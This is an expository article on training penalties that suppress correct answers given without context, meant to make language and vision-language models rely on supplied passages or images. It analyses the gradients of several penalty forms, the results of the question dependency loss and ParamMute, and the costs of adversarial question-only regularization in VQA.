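# Penalising Correct Answers Given Without Context: How It Makes Models Rely on Supplied Context, and Its Side Effects

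## Answering from memory and answering from context

A context-free penalty is a training term that lowers the probability a model gives to the correct answer when the passage, document or image that belongs with the question is missing. It is meant to make the model rely on the supplied material instead of what it learned in earlier training. Researchers have used it mainly in systems that answer questions about images. The method assumes that a model can answer either from memory or from the supplied material, and a football example illustrates both.

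In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the language model LLaMA a passage listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct until the 2022 final. Much of LLaMA's training text was written before that final. The correct total is still three, since Argentina lost the July 2026 final to Spain, according to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026).

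The passage in this example is the context. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The passage is conflicting context because it supports a different answer from the one the model recalls. A context-free question is one whose context has been removed, blanked or swapped for something unrelated, and closed-book accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly with no context. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) defines knowledge by the same test, so a model "knows" whatever it answers correctly without context.

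Later models rarely make LLaMA's mistake, at least in so plain a form. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) showed models real documents that contradicted their wrong closed-book answers. The three models it reports on most fully kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single false sentence in front of each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Memory still had some effect, since those rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer.

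Smaller open models are less uniform. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 of them on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53), but rewording the question could change a single model's result by tens of percentage points. The amount a penalty would need to correct therefore depends a good deal on the model and the prompt.

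### Probability, loss and context gain

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the tokens before it. The probability of a one-token answer, such as "three", is just the probability of that token.

Training changes a model's weights so that it gives the desired answer more probability. The usual measure of the model's error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the desired answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.51 for 0.60 and 1.90 for 0.15. The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step lowers the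 loss by moving every weight slightly against its slope. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, generally with far fewer examples.

Lowering the probability of "three" raises the probability of other answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. A loss that mentions only "three" does not specify which answers those are. The same weights also process the question both with and without the passage, so a training step aimed at one case will usually change the answer probabilities in the other.

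Context gain is the logarithm of the answer's probability given context and question, minus the logarithm of its probability given the question alone. Suppose a model gives "three" a probability of 0.60 with the World Cup passage and 0.15 without it. The context gain is log 0.60 − log 0.15 = log 4, or about 1.39, which is also the drop in loss from 1.90 to 0.51. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.20 with the passage and 0.70 without it, the gain for "two" is about −1.25, because the passage is evidence against that answer. Shi and colleagues call the ratio inside the logarithm pointwise mutual information and use it to favour words that the context has made more likely.

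A large context gain does not prove good reading, because the gain also rises when the context-free probability falls. If the context-free probability of "three" drops from 0.15 to 0.015 and the probability with the passage stays at 0.60, the gain rises to log 40, about 3.69, although the model handles the passage exactly as before. If the probability with the passage also drops, to 0.30, the model has become worse at the task, yet the gain is still 3.00, more than double its original value. A context-free penalty, which in its simplest form adds the log-probability of the correct context-free answer to the loss, directly lowers the context-free probability, so one also has to check accuracy with the context present.

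### Correct answers with the context removed

Interest in such penalties began in visual question answering, where systems asked about a photograph could often answer correctly without using it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, counted answers in the widely used VQA dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". A system that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. An answer that the wording of a question makes likely before the image is considered is usually called a language prior. A model without the images scored 48.2% on the whole dataset, compared with 60.4% for the best model that had them.

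Goyal and colleagues responded by collecting a second, similar image for each question that changed the answer. The best model trained on the old data fell to 54.2% on the rebalanced set. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced VQA-CP, which re-divides the same data so that no combination of question type and answer occurs in both the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Every model they tried dropped sharply, the strongest from 61.0% on the original division to 34.4%.

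Tests based on written passages had the same weakness. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained reading-comprehension systems on data in which the passages were random. On fill-in-the-blank questions about names in children's stories, one such system scored 50.6%, compared with 74.9% with the real passages. On missing prepositions, another did slightly better without the passage than with it. SQuAD, a dataset where the system must pick a span of words out of the passage, was the exception, with a score of 4.0 without the right passage and 79.1 with it. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained systems without passages on three exams with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. These systems scored 57%, 69% and 52%, compared with 85%, 84% and 70% for systems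 that had the passages.

These results all come from older, small networks that learned shortcuts from the training half of the same dataset that later tested them. Current models don't need that training to answer without the documents. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the documents from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require combining several documents. GPT-4o still matched the reference answer exactly 41% of the time, compared with 69% when it had the documents. Model size contributes to this. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that closed-book accuracy rises with size across a family of small language models, and that the smaller ones gain more from a passage containing the answer.

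Models can also answer many questions about images without seeing them. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models, and four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The models often described the missing images in detail. Performance declined when the models were told there was no image and asked to guess, so closed-book accuracy depends partly on the prompt. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models gave 11,102 correct answers with images and 6,570 without, out of 31,248 attempts in each condition. The models acknowledged that an image was missing in only 9.2% of the text-only attempts.

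Some of these correct answers are luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 2,190 of 4,751 image questions (46%) were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. But over half of those questions were multiple-choice or yes/no, and the five models had five chances at each. The choice of questions matters as much. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which generated its benchmark questions from the images, models' scores fell by 34 to 61 percentage points on the easiest condition when the image was removed. Questions about obscure documents are also hard to answer without the source. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) uses public records such as inspection reports and tax filings, and models could guess only 9–15% of its answers without them, about 3% by pure chance. Benchmark builders now routinely screen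 for questions that models can answer without context. *RECON* (2026) tested 1,604 questions on three models with no documents attached and removed the 190 that more than one model could answer.

A high closed-book score is also weak evidence that a model reads supplied text well. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists of facts, Gemma 4 31B scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini from memory but higher once both had the source page.

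### Dataset regularities and facts about the world

A model can answer correctly without context for different reasons. In one dataset of questions about photographs, "tennis" answers 41% of sport questions because of which photographs and questions its makers happened to collect. The question writers could see the photographs, and Goyal and colleagues note that they asked about a clock tower only when there was one in the picture. A model can learn this pattern without learning anything about clock towers. Asadi and colleagues give a more recent example. They fine-tuned a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same dataset, it beat both the frontier models and the radiologists.

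By contrast, the fact that Argentina has won three World Cups is true in any dataset, and a person who asks a model about it without supplying a passage would want the answer.

The border between dataset quirks and general knowledge is not always sharp. For 22% of the questions in VQA, the workers whom Goyal and colleagues hired could not find a similar image with a different answer. Often the object was too small in the original picture, but these questions also included "What color is the banana?", where "yellow" is both a language prior and the usual colour of bananas. In the exam questions of Liusie and colleagues, one item asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers "David" among the options, which anyone can rule out without reading the passage. Their passage-free system, trained on English exams for Chinese school pupils, scored 54% on a separate test of everyday common sense. Quirks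 of one dataset should not carry over to another, so part of what the system had learned was general. The transfer was limited, though, as a passage-free system trained on the common-sense test scored 28% on a set of logic questions, hardly above chance.

With large models, the benchmark itself may have been in the training text. Fang and colleagues treat correct context-free answers as a sign of this "leakage", and tested for it by rewording the questions while leaving the documents in place. Qwen3-8B dropped from 0.83 to 0.50 on one dataset, as one would expect of a model that had memorised the wording. Phi-4 rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on the same questions, which memorisation does not easily explain. HotpotQA's questions draw on Wikipedia, so a model may also get them right just from knowing what Wikipedia contains.

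A context-free penalty uses only a question and its correct answer, so it cannot make any of these distinctions and treats "tennis" and "three" the same way. Losing "tennis" does no harm outside the dataset, but losing "three" makes the model a poorer source of facts. That is contrary to what Shaier and colleagues ask of an ideal system, which should change its answer when relevant context conflicts with memory but should also answer as many questions as possible without context. They separate questions about the world ("Who is the current president?") from questions about a particular passage ("What did the narrator mean by…"). A penalty confined to questions about a passage ought to do less harm, because they involve little general knowledge that the model could lose.

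### Why rely on supplied material

The main reason to push a model towards its context, despite that risk, is that documents are easier to manage than weights. Training a large model takes months, and facts go out of date in the meantime. The 2026 final left Argentina's total at three, but as Fouilhé and colleagues point out, it meant that Argentina were no longer the reigning champions, as models had learned they were. Kortukov and colleagues note that supplying documents when a question is asked lets an operator update the system's information without retraining it, and lets a reader trace an answer to an identified source. An operator can also withdraw a document that proves wrong, which is much easier than removing a single fact from the weights.

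The argument is more urgent for images. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose scans and skin photographs they had never attached, and its frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails silently, a model that relies on its priors will still produce a diagnosis.

But a model that relies on context can repeat the context's errors. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, argue that whether a model should follow the context depends on what the user wants. A user who asks what a company policy or contract states wants the model to follow the document exactly, while a user who asks a factual question wants it to check the retrieved page against its memory, because the page may be false or planted. Current models do not reliably switch between the two, even when asked. When Jeripity Venkata told five models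 to use their own knowledge, they still repeated the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

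## The penalty as a training objective

Training never uses a context-free penalty alone, since that would only teach a model to avoid correct answers. It adds the penalty to the usual loss on the complete example. For a context c, a question q and a correct answer a, the combined loss is

loss = −log P(a | c, q) + λ · penalty(P(a | q))

The usual loss falls as the answer becomes more probable with the context, and the penalty falls as the same answer becomes less probable without it. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

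The simplest penalty is log P(a | q). With λ = 1, the combined loss is then exactly minus the context gain, so it also rewards the change in the World Cup example, which halved the probability of "three" with the passage and cut it tenfold without the passage. If the penalty is P(a | q) itself, the same change raises the loss from 0.66 to 1.22, so training would not favour it.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derived the logarithmic version differently. They worked on natural language inference, where a classifier predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. Many classifiers did well using only the second sentence, because words such as "nobody" tended to appear in contradictions. So they used the probability of the first sentence given the second sentence and the correct label, which cannot be computed from the second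 sentence alone. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of that probability is log P(label | both sentences) − log P(label | second sentence), plus a term they treated as constant.

This derivation needs P(label | second sentence) to be an accurate estimate of how easy the label is to guess. A language model's response to a question without context is a separate output, and training can lower the probability it gives the correct answer without making that answer harder to guess. Belinkov and colleagues trained an additional classifier to guess the label as well as it could, which makes their main method adversarial.

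### Three penalties and their gradients

Other functions of P can serve as the penalty, and the choice determines which answers training affects most. A network gives each candidate answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If z is the correct answer's logit and S is the sum of the other exponentials, then P = e^z / (e^z + S), so dP/dz = P(1 − P). The gradient of each penalty with respect to z is P(1 − P) times the penalty's slope with respect to P, which is 1/P for log P, 1 for P, and 1/(1 − P) for −log(1 − P).

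| Penalty | Gradient on the answer's logit | At P = 0.9 | At P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log P | 1 − P | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| P | P(1 − P) | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| −log(1 − P) | P | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The log P penalty has little effect on answers with high probability and pushes about ten times harder once the probability has fallen to 1%, which is the reverse of what is needed. It also never stops pushing, because log P has no lower limit. The −log(1 − P) penalty is strongest on high-probability answers and weakens as P falls. Minimising P itself gives the largest gradient (0.25) at P = 0.5 and small gradients near 0 and 1, so it is slow to shift answers the model gives with very high confidence.

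If a model ignores its context completely, P is the same with and without it, so using log P as the penalty makes the combined loss (λ − 1) log P. The penalty weakens the usual loss when λ is below 1 and cancels it when λ is 1. When λ is above 1, the model minimises the loss by driving the probability of the correct answer towards zero. With P as the penalty, the loss is lowest at P = 1/λ for any λ above 1. With −log(1 − P), it is lowest at P = 1/(1 + λ). Under these two penalties, a model that can't use its context ends up hedging, which is much less destructive than driving P towards zero.

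Research on unlearning, a related method for making a model forget particular data, provides evidence of what the log P term does to large language models. The basic unlearning method, gradient ascent, minimises log P of the text to be forgotten. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, attribute its failures to the factor 1/P in its gradient, which gives most weight to tokens that the model has already largely forgotten. They ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps. By their gradient-based estimate, the damage to performance on other data was about as large as the forgetting, and was worst between steps 20 and 40. Multiplying each token's term by a power of its own probability made the damage considerably smaller. When the power is one and the multiplier is treated as a constant, the gradient equals that of minimising P.

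The usual loss in the combined objective may not prevent this kind of collapse. Its counterpart in unlearning is a loss term on the retain set, the examples on which the model is trained to keep its old behaviour. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that minimising log P can produce gibberish even with this term. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that a network's weights and gradients can grow without limit under gradient ascent. *CALIBURN* (2026) instead uses an unlearning loss whose gradients are larger for confident tokens and smaller for suppressed ones, as with −log(1 − P).

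A penalty on P has a further problem when answers are several tokens long, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A ten-token answer with every token at 0.5 has a probability of about 0.001, which leaves the penalty almost no gradient even though each token is still quite likely. Applying the penalty to each token separately avoids this. The log P penalty already works that way, since the logarithm of the answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. The problem also doesn't arise in systems that choose one answer from a fixed list, as the visual question answering systems of 2020 did.

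### The question dependency loss

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, used a very simple form of the penalty on one of those systems. They began with a different task, deciding whether an image belongs with a question. They paired each question with its original image to make a relevant pair and with a random image to make an irrelevant one, so no human labelling was necessary. They then treated the model's probability for the correct answer as its confidence that the pair was relevant.

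The standard loss for this kind of yes-or-no decision is −log P for a relevant pair, which is the usual loss, and −log(1 − P) for an irrelevant pair. Zhu and colleagues called the second the question dependency loss. A model that still gives the correct answer when shown an unrelated image is presumably relying on the question.

In the experiments, the researchers minimised P directly rather than −log(1 − P) because they found training more stable that way, which they attributed to a steadier gradient. The slope of −log(1 − P) with respect to P does grow without limit as P approaches 1. With respect to the logit, neither gradient exceeds 1, but at P = 0.9 the gradient of −log(1 − P) is still ten times as large as that of P. The training schedule probably made this difference more important. The model trained for 12 epochs (passes through the data) on the usual loss alone and then for 20 with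 the penalty added, so it already had confident language priors when the penalty was introduced.

The base model was UpDn, a 2018 system that attends to objects detected in the image. The random images came from the same batch of 256 examples. Zhu and colleagues tried two versions of the usual loss: cross-entropy, with a penalty weight of 1.2, and a multi-label loss that allows several acceptable answers, with a penalty weight of 3.

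The multi-label version averaged 57.59% over ten runs on VQA-CP v2, the later version of the benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test. The previous best method, which used human explanations, had reached 49.50%, and UpDn without the penalty reached 41.53%. With cross-entropy, the penalty raised UpDn from 38.28% to 52.63%. The penalised model scored 52.71% with only a fifth of the training data. The penalty also improved two other base models by 12.7 and 13.5 points.

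The gain varied widely by question type. Accuracy nearly doubled on yes/no questions, from 43.5% to 86.5%, and rose from 13.6% to 29.9% on number questions, but only from 48.2% to 50.0% on all others. Yes/no questions have only two plausible answers, so making the one that was common in training less likely makes the other more likely, and the test set tends to favour that other answer. Either better use of the image or a general tendency to avoid the most common training answers would raise the score.

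The penalty did no visible harm on the ordinary VQA v2 set. A loss might have been expected there, because language priors are useful when the training and validation data share the same common answers. After a shorter schedule of 6 and then 10 epochs, the penalised model scored 63.73%, hardly an improvement on UpDn's 63.48%. The four competing methods all scored below UpDn, between 57.96% and 62.75%. However, these questions all came with their images, so the scores don't measure how much the model could still answer without them.

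The method was sensitive to the weight. With the multi-label loss, a weight of 3 worked best. Smaller values gave unsatisfactory accuracy, and a large one could make the model collapse after several epochs. The calculation for a model that ignores its context suggests why. With cross-entropy, such a model would do best by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.83 at the chosen weight of 1.2, but only 0.1 at a weight of 10. So early in training, before the model has learned to tell matching images from random ones, a large weight mostly teaches it to avoid correct answers.

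### Missing, blank and unrelated contexts

Zhu and colleagues used unrelated images, but the context can also be empty or blanked. An empty context is the easiest choice for a language model, but the prompt is then identical to a question asked with nothing attached, so the penalty directly reduces closed-book accuracy. A blanked context, such as a grey image or a passage of filler, keeps the usual format and, at least in principle, doesn't affect how the model answers questions with nothing attached. However, it is very easy to recognise, so a model can learn to lower the probability of its answer whenever the image is grey and change nothing else.

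An unrelated context looks like any other input, so the model has to compare it with the question. However, it may support the correct answer by chance. Zhu and colleagues considered this very unlikely because there are so many images to draw from, but one of their own examples is a question about the colour of grass, and many other photographs show green grass. Similarly, if the correct answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no", it is also correct for most other photographs. In such cases, the penalty lowers the probability of an answer that the random image supports.

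Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, acknowledge the same problem with sentence pairs. A pair labelled neutral may well stay neutral after a random sentence replaces the first one. They penalised correct labels on such swapped pairs, letting the penalty change only the part of the network that encodes the second sentence. Test accuracy on SNLI, a standard inference dataset, fell from 84.22% to 78.30% with the best settings, and fell further as they swapped more pairs. In their other paper, on transfer between datasets, Belinkov and colleagues found that the swapping method beat the ordinary classifier on only 5 of 12 other datasets. Some of those gains were large (31 points on one dataset), but accuracy on SNLI fell by 11 points on average. These were small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of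 how much accuracy a modern language model would lose.

The context-free questions should also be the same questions that appear with context. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* with a related method, using reinforcement learning to train language models to answer when a passage was sufficient and to reply "I don't know" when it was not. In one run, every question with a sufficient passage required combining several facts, and every question with an insufficient passage required a single fact. Llama-3.1-8B mostly learned to distinguish the two kinds of question. It declined to answer 62% of the single-fact questions when the passage was sufficient, and answered 63% of the several-fact questions when the passage was insufficient.

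When every training question came with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage, the same model learned to choose correctly between answering and declining more often. It got both versions right for 79% of the single-fact questions, up from 50% before training, and 72% of the several-fact ones, up from 38%. Zhang and colleagues made their insufficient passages by removing, replacing or blurring only the key information. These edits are harder to detect than a random swap because the passage is still about the right subject.

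### Uniform and "cannot answer" targets

All three penalties lower the probability of one answer without specifying what should replace it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can reduce an answer's probability either by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other answers, and the effect on confidence depends on which answers gain. The alternative is to train the model to give a specific response when the question comes without context.

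One possible target is a uniform distribution, which makes every answer equally likely. Belinkov and colleagues note that guesses from the second sentence alone should ideally be uniform if the label depends on both sentences. Training towards a uniform distribution over K answers puts a gradient of P − 1/K on the correct answer's logit, which pushes the logit down when P is above 1/K and up when P is below it. This is sensible for three inference labels or four exam options, but not for an open question, since a language model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability will produce nonsense.

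A language model can instead learn to reply that it cannot answer. If training treats "I don't know" as the correct response, the gradient on the old answer's logit is P, as with the −log(1 − P) penalty, but training now shifts probability to "I don't know". *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a similar idea to stabilise unlearning, adding losses on "safe answers" to the gradient ascent term. When passages were insufficient, Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for any answer, right or wrong. A context-free penalty is narrower because it lowers only the probability of the correct answer, so the model can still guess a wrong one. Training a model to say "I don't know" may make it decline too often, as Zhang and colleagues found when they increased the share of "I don't know" examples.

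### The penalty in a text-only language model

Direct tests of the penalty on text-only language models are rare. One is *ParamMute*, in which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to answer questions from retrieved documents. They added a second term to the usual loss, with equal weight: γ − log P(a | c, q) + log P(a | q), set to zero when negative. This log P penalty switches off once the context gain exceeds the margin γ, so training can't keep lowering it without limit, as it can with plain log P. They raised γ from 1 to 5 during training. A context gain of 5 means the document makes the answer about 148 times as likely. The trained model gave the correct answers extremely low probability without the documents and much higher probability with them.

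*ParamMute* also switches off parts of eight of the model's layers, which makes the effect of the loss hard to isolate. Huang and colleagues tested a version without that step on questions where the model's memory contradicted a correct document. Averaged over six datasets, its answers agreed with the document 69.5% of the time and with the model's memory 7.0% of the time, compared with 63.4% and 10.9% for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning with documents reached 67.8% and 6.8%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty therefore added less than two points of agreement with the document and did not reduce the use of memory. No comparable test of the P or −log(1 − P) penalty on a text-only language model seems to exist.

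### Whether the penalty forces a model to read

The case for the penalty rests on a short argument:

1. A model ignores its context because its memory is enough to produce the answer.
2. The penalty takes away the option of answering from memory.
3. The usual loss still requires the correct answer when the context is present.
4. The model must therefore read the answer in the context.

The claim about memory is plausible, and the gradient of the usual loss supports it. That loss pushes up the answer's logit with strength 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives the answer. If memory alone brings P to 0.9, training does little to teach the model to read the passage. Zhang and colleagues also found that all 39 models they tested sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage didn't contain it, despite instructions to use only the passage. Within most model families, the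 larger models did so more often. This shows that models use memory to fill gaps, but not that they ignore a passage that does contain the answer. Jeripity Venkata's experiments showed that recent models usually follow a sentence in the prompt even when it is false.

It is less clear that the penalty removes the model's memory, because it lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the model may remember a different one. If LLaMA recalls "two" World Cups, a penalty on "three" leaves in place, and even slightly strengthens, the kind of mistaken memory that the context should overrule.

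The conclusion is the most doubtful step, because it doesn't follow even if the earlier steps are true. The penalty discourages answers from memory only on inputs where the context is missing. A model could satisfy both parts of the loss by learning to suppress the remembered answer when there is no context and give it when there is. Given any passage about Argentina and the World Cup, such a model would answer "three" from memory without using the number in the text. Its training loss could be as low as that of a model that uses the text.

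The choice of context-free input affects how crude this switch can be. With empty or blank contexts, the model only has to detect whether a passage is present. With unrelated contexts, it has to check that the passage is on the right subject. If the passages lack only the key fact, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, it has to check for that fact, which is close to reading. Even then, it could find the sentence about World Cup wins and still answer from memory. Only a conflicting context shows the difference. If a passage gives Argentina four titles, a model that reads would answer "four", while a model with a switch would answer "three".

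## Penalising through a question-only adversary

Under an earlier method for visual question answering, a model cannot suppress its remembered answer when the image is missing and still use it when the image is present, because the method acts on the question's encoding, the list of numbers that represents the question inside the network. Most systems of the time computed this encoding before combining it with the image, so it was the same with or without an image. Anything training removes from the encoding is therefore also missing when the model has an image and needs to know what the question asks.

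### The adversary and the reversed gradient

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a second, small classifier to the question encoding. This classifier, the adversary, never receives the image. Each training step works as follows:

1. The question encoder turns the question into an encoding e, and the main model combines e with the image to predict the answer.
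2. The adversary predicts the answer from e alone.
3. The main model's weights, including the encoder's, move to lower the usual loss, L_VQA = −log P(a | image, e).
4. The adversary's weights move to lower its own loss, L_adv = −log P_adv(a | e).
5. The encoder's weights also move to raise L_adv, which makes the answer harder to predict from e.

The whole procedure is a min-max problem, with λ again as the weight of the penalty:

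min (main model) max (adversary) of L_VQA − λ · L_adv

Because L_adv has a minus sign, maximising the expression over the adversary's weights makes the adversary as accurate as possible. Minimising it over the main model's weights trains the main model to answer correctly while making the adversary inaccurate.

Ordinary training software adjusts every weight to lower the loss, so minimising the adversary's loss would also train the encoder to help the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversarial classifier. The layer passes the encoding through unchanged during the forward pass and multiplies the gradients by −λ during the backward pass. The adversary therefore trains normally, while the encoder is trained to make the adversary's task harder.

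Ganin and Lempitsky wanted an image classifier that would work on a new kind of image, such as digits on photographic backgrounds instead of plain ones. Their adversary predicted which kind of image the network had been given, information the main classifier did not need. In visual question answering, the adversary and the main model both predict the answer, so their objectives conflict much more directly.

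### What the encoding loses

The adversary's term in the combined loss is λ log P_adv(a | e). This is the log P penalty again, except that the probability comes from a separate classifier, so the main model cannot reduce it just by lowering its own output probability. The adversary also limits how far the penalty can fall, because it can always ignore the encoding and predict answers from their overall frequency. If the adversary's training keeps up with the encoder's, the encoder cannot push the adversary's loss above the loss from those predictions, whereas a direct log P penalty has no lower limit.

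With an ideal adversary, L_adv equals the entropy of the answer given the encoding. Entropy measures uncertainty, and ranges from zero when one answer is certain to its maximum when all answers are equally likely. The method therefore penalises all the information the encoding carries about the answer, including information that has nothing to do with bias. Suppose half the questions ask for a colour (red or blue) and half ask for yes or no, with all four answers equally common. The adversary's loss is log 4, or 1.39, if the encoding carries no information about the question, and log 2, or 0.69, if it carries only the question type. The penalty thus favours removing the question type from the encoding, even though this dataset has no language priors.

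Ramakrishnan and colleagues recognised this problem, writing that at large values of λ the encoder may fail to learn even that a question beginning "What color" requires a colour. The difficulty goes beyond the choice of λ, because the words that convey a question's meaning also hint at its likely answer. For example, any encoding that identifies a question as being about sport also lets a classifier guess "tennis".

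The method worked in a toy experiment where the misleading feature could be separated from the useful one. Belinkov and colleagues generated pairs of letter strings in which the second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. In the training data, they added the letter "c" to the second string of every true pair. An ordinary classifier learned to look for the "c" and scored 50%, or chance, on test data without it. With a sufficiently strong adversary, the classifier scored 100%. The encoder could drop the "c" and keep the first letter, which doesn't predict the correct label on its own.

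A direct penalty on the output lets the encoder keep all of this information, as long as the final answer changes when the image is missing. It also works with more kinds of model. Current language models process the passage and question together in the same layers, so they have no obvious place to attach a question-only adversary.

### The difference of entropies

Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term because a prior is not always a fault. "Blue" is a reasonable first guess for the colour of the sky, as long as the model changes its answer when the image shows a grey sky. The term is the entropy of the adversary's prediction minus the entropy of the main model's prediction, and training rewards larger values. If the adversary gives two colours 50% each and the main model gives them 90% and 10%, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.33 respectively, and the difference is 0.37.

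The difference of entropies resembles context gain, since both compare the prediction with and without the image, but it ignores which answer is correct. A main model that is 90% sure of the wrong colour gets the same 0.37, and only the usual loss corrects this error. For this reason, the new term changes only the question encoder. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the term change the rest of the main model, the model could become very confident regardless of the image, which led to severe overfitting.

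The adversary and the entropy term worked much better together than separately. On VQA-CP v2, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN), an older system, scored 24.96% with neither, 27.24% with the adversary, 25.75% with the entropy term and 33.29% with both. With the adversary alone, SAN's accuracy began to fall once λ passed about 0.2. Adding the entropy term allowed a much wider range of λ values.

UpDn, the stronger system that Zhu and colleagues later used, gained only 1.4 points overall, from 39.74% to 41.17%. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.27% to 65.49%, but its accuracy on open-ended questions (those answered with neither yes/no nor a number) fell from 46.05% to 35.48%. SAN's accuracy on open-ended questions, by contrast, rose by about four points.

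Accuracy on ordinary data seemed to drop only slightly. With both terms, SAN lost 0.10 points on the VQA v2 validation set and UpDn lost 0.73. SAN lost 3.71 points on the older and more biased VQA v1, but gained 16.55 on the corresponding VQA-CP v1.

### A much larger cost on familiar data

Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, tested the adversary without the entropy term and found much greater damage. They used Pythia, an implementation of UpDn, with a two-layer adversary. They held out a random 10% of the VQA-CP training data to measure accuracy on new questions with the same common answers as in training. They also retrained the models with the same settings on the original VQA datasets. All figures below are percentages.

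| Training | VQA-CP test | Held-out VQA-CP training data | Original VQA validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, no adversary | 37.87 | 65.79 | 62.68 |
| v1, adversary | 45.69 | 46.94 | 46.34 |
| v1, adversary phased in | 44.09 | 46.45 | 46.71 |
| v2, no adversary | 38.80 | 67.76 | 63.27 |
| v2, adversary | 36.33 | 50.63 | 48.78 |
| v2, adversary phased in | 42.33 | 56.90 | 51.92 |

On v1, the adversary raised test accuracy by about 8 points and lowered held-out accuracy by about 19. Some loss is natural because language priors help on the held-out data. But the held-out questions came with their images, so a model that had simply started using the image instead of guessing should have answered many of them correctly. Across the runs on v1, higher test scores tended to go with lower held-out scores.

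The test gains are probably somewhat inflated. VQA-CP has no validation set whose answer distribution differs from those of the training and test sets, so Ramakrishnan et al. and Grand and Belinkov both used test scores to choose their settings.

The gains on v1 also came entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.58% to 77.64%. Accuracy fell by about one point on number questions and from 42.71% to 26.97% on open-ended questions. The changes were larger still for particular openings, such as "Is there a", where accuracy rose from 16.75% to 93.41%. "No" was correct for about 90% of these questions in the training set and much less often in the test set, so the gain, like that of Zhu and colleagues, may partly reflect a switch to "yes". *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) makes the broader criticism that researchers designed almost all published VQA-CP methods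 specifically for the benchmark's test set.

By contrast, accuracy on questions beginning "What color is the" fell from 47.71% to 21.36%. Colour questions have many possible answers, and a model has to restrict its answer to colours before the image can help.

### Mustard, beaches and parrots

Grand and Belinkov also examined a random sample of the v1 model's wrong answers to open-ended questions and sorted them by hand into four rough categories. In the first, the model gave the wrong kind of answer. Asked "What animal is pictured?", it answered "beach" in one case and "wedding" in another. Both answers may describe their photographs, but neither is an animal. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had predicted this failure for an encoding without question types.

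The second category involved ordinary knowledge. The model did poorly on one question that depended on mustard being yellow and another that depended on sunsets being orange. Like the direct penalty, the adversary does not distinguish such facts from dataset quirks such as "tennis".

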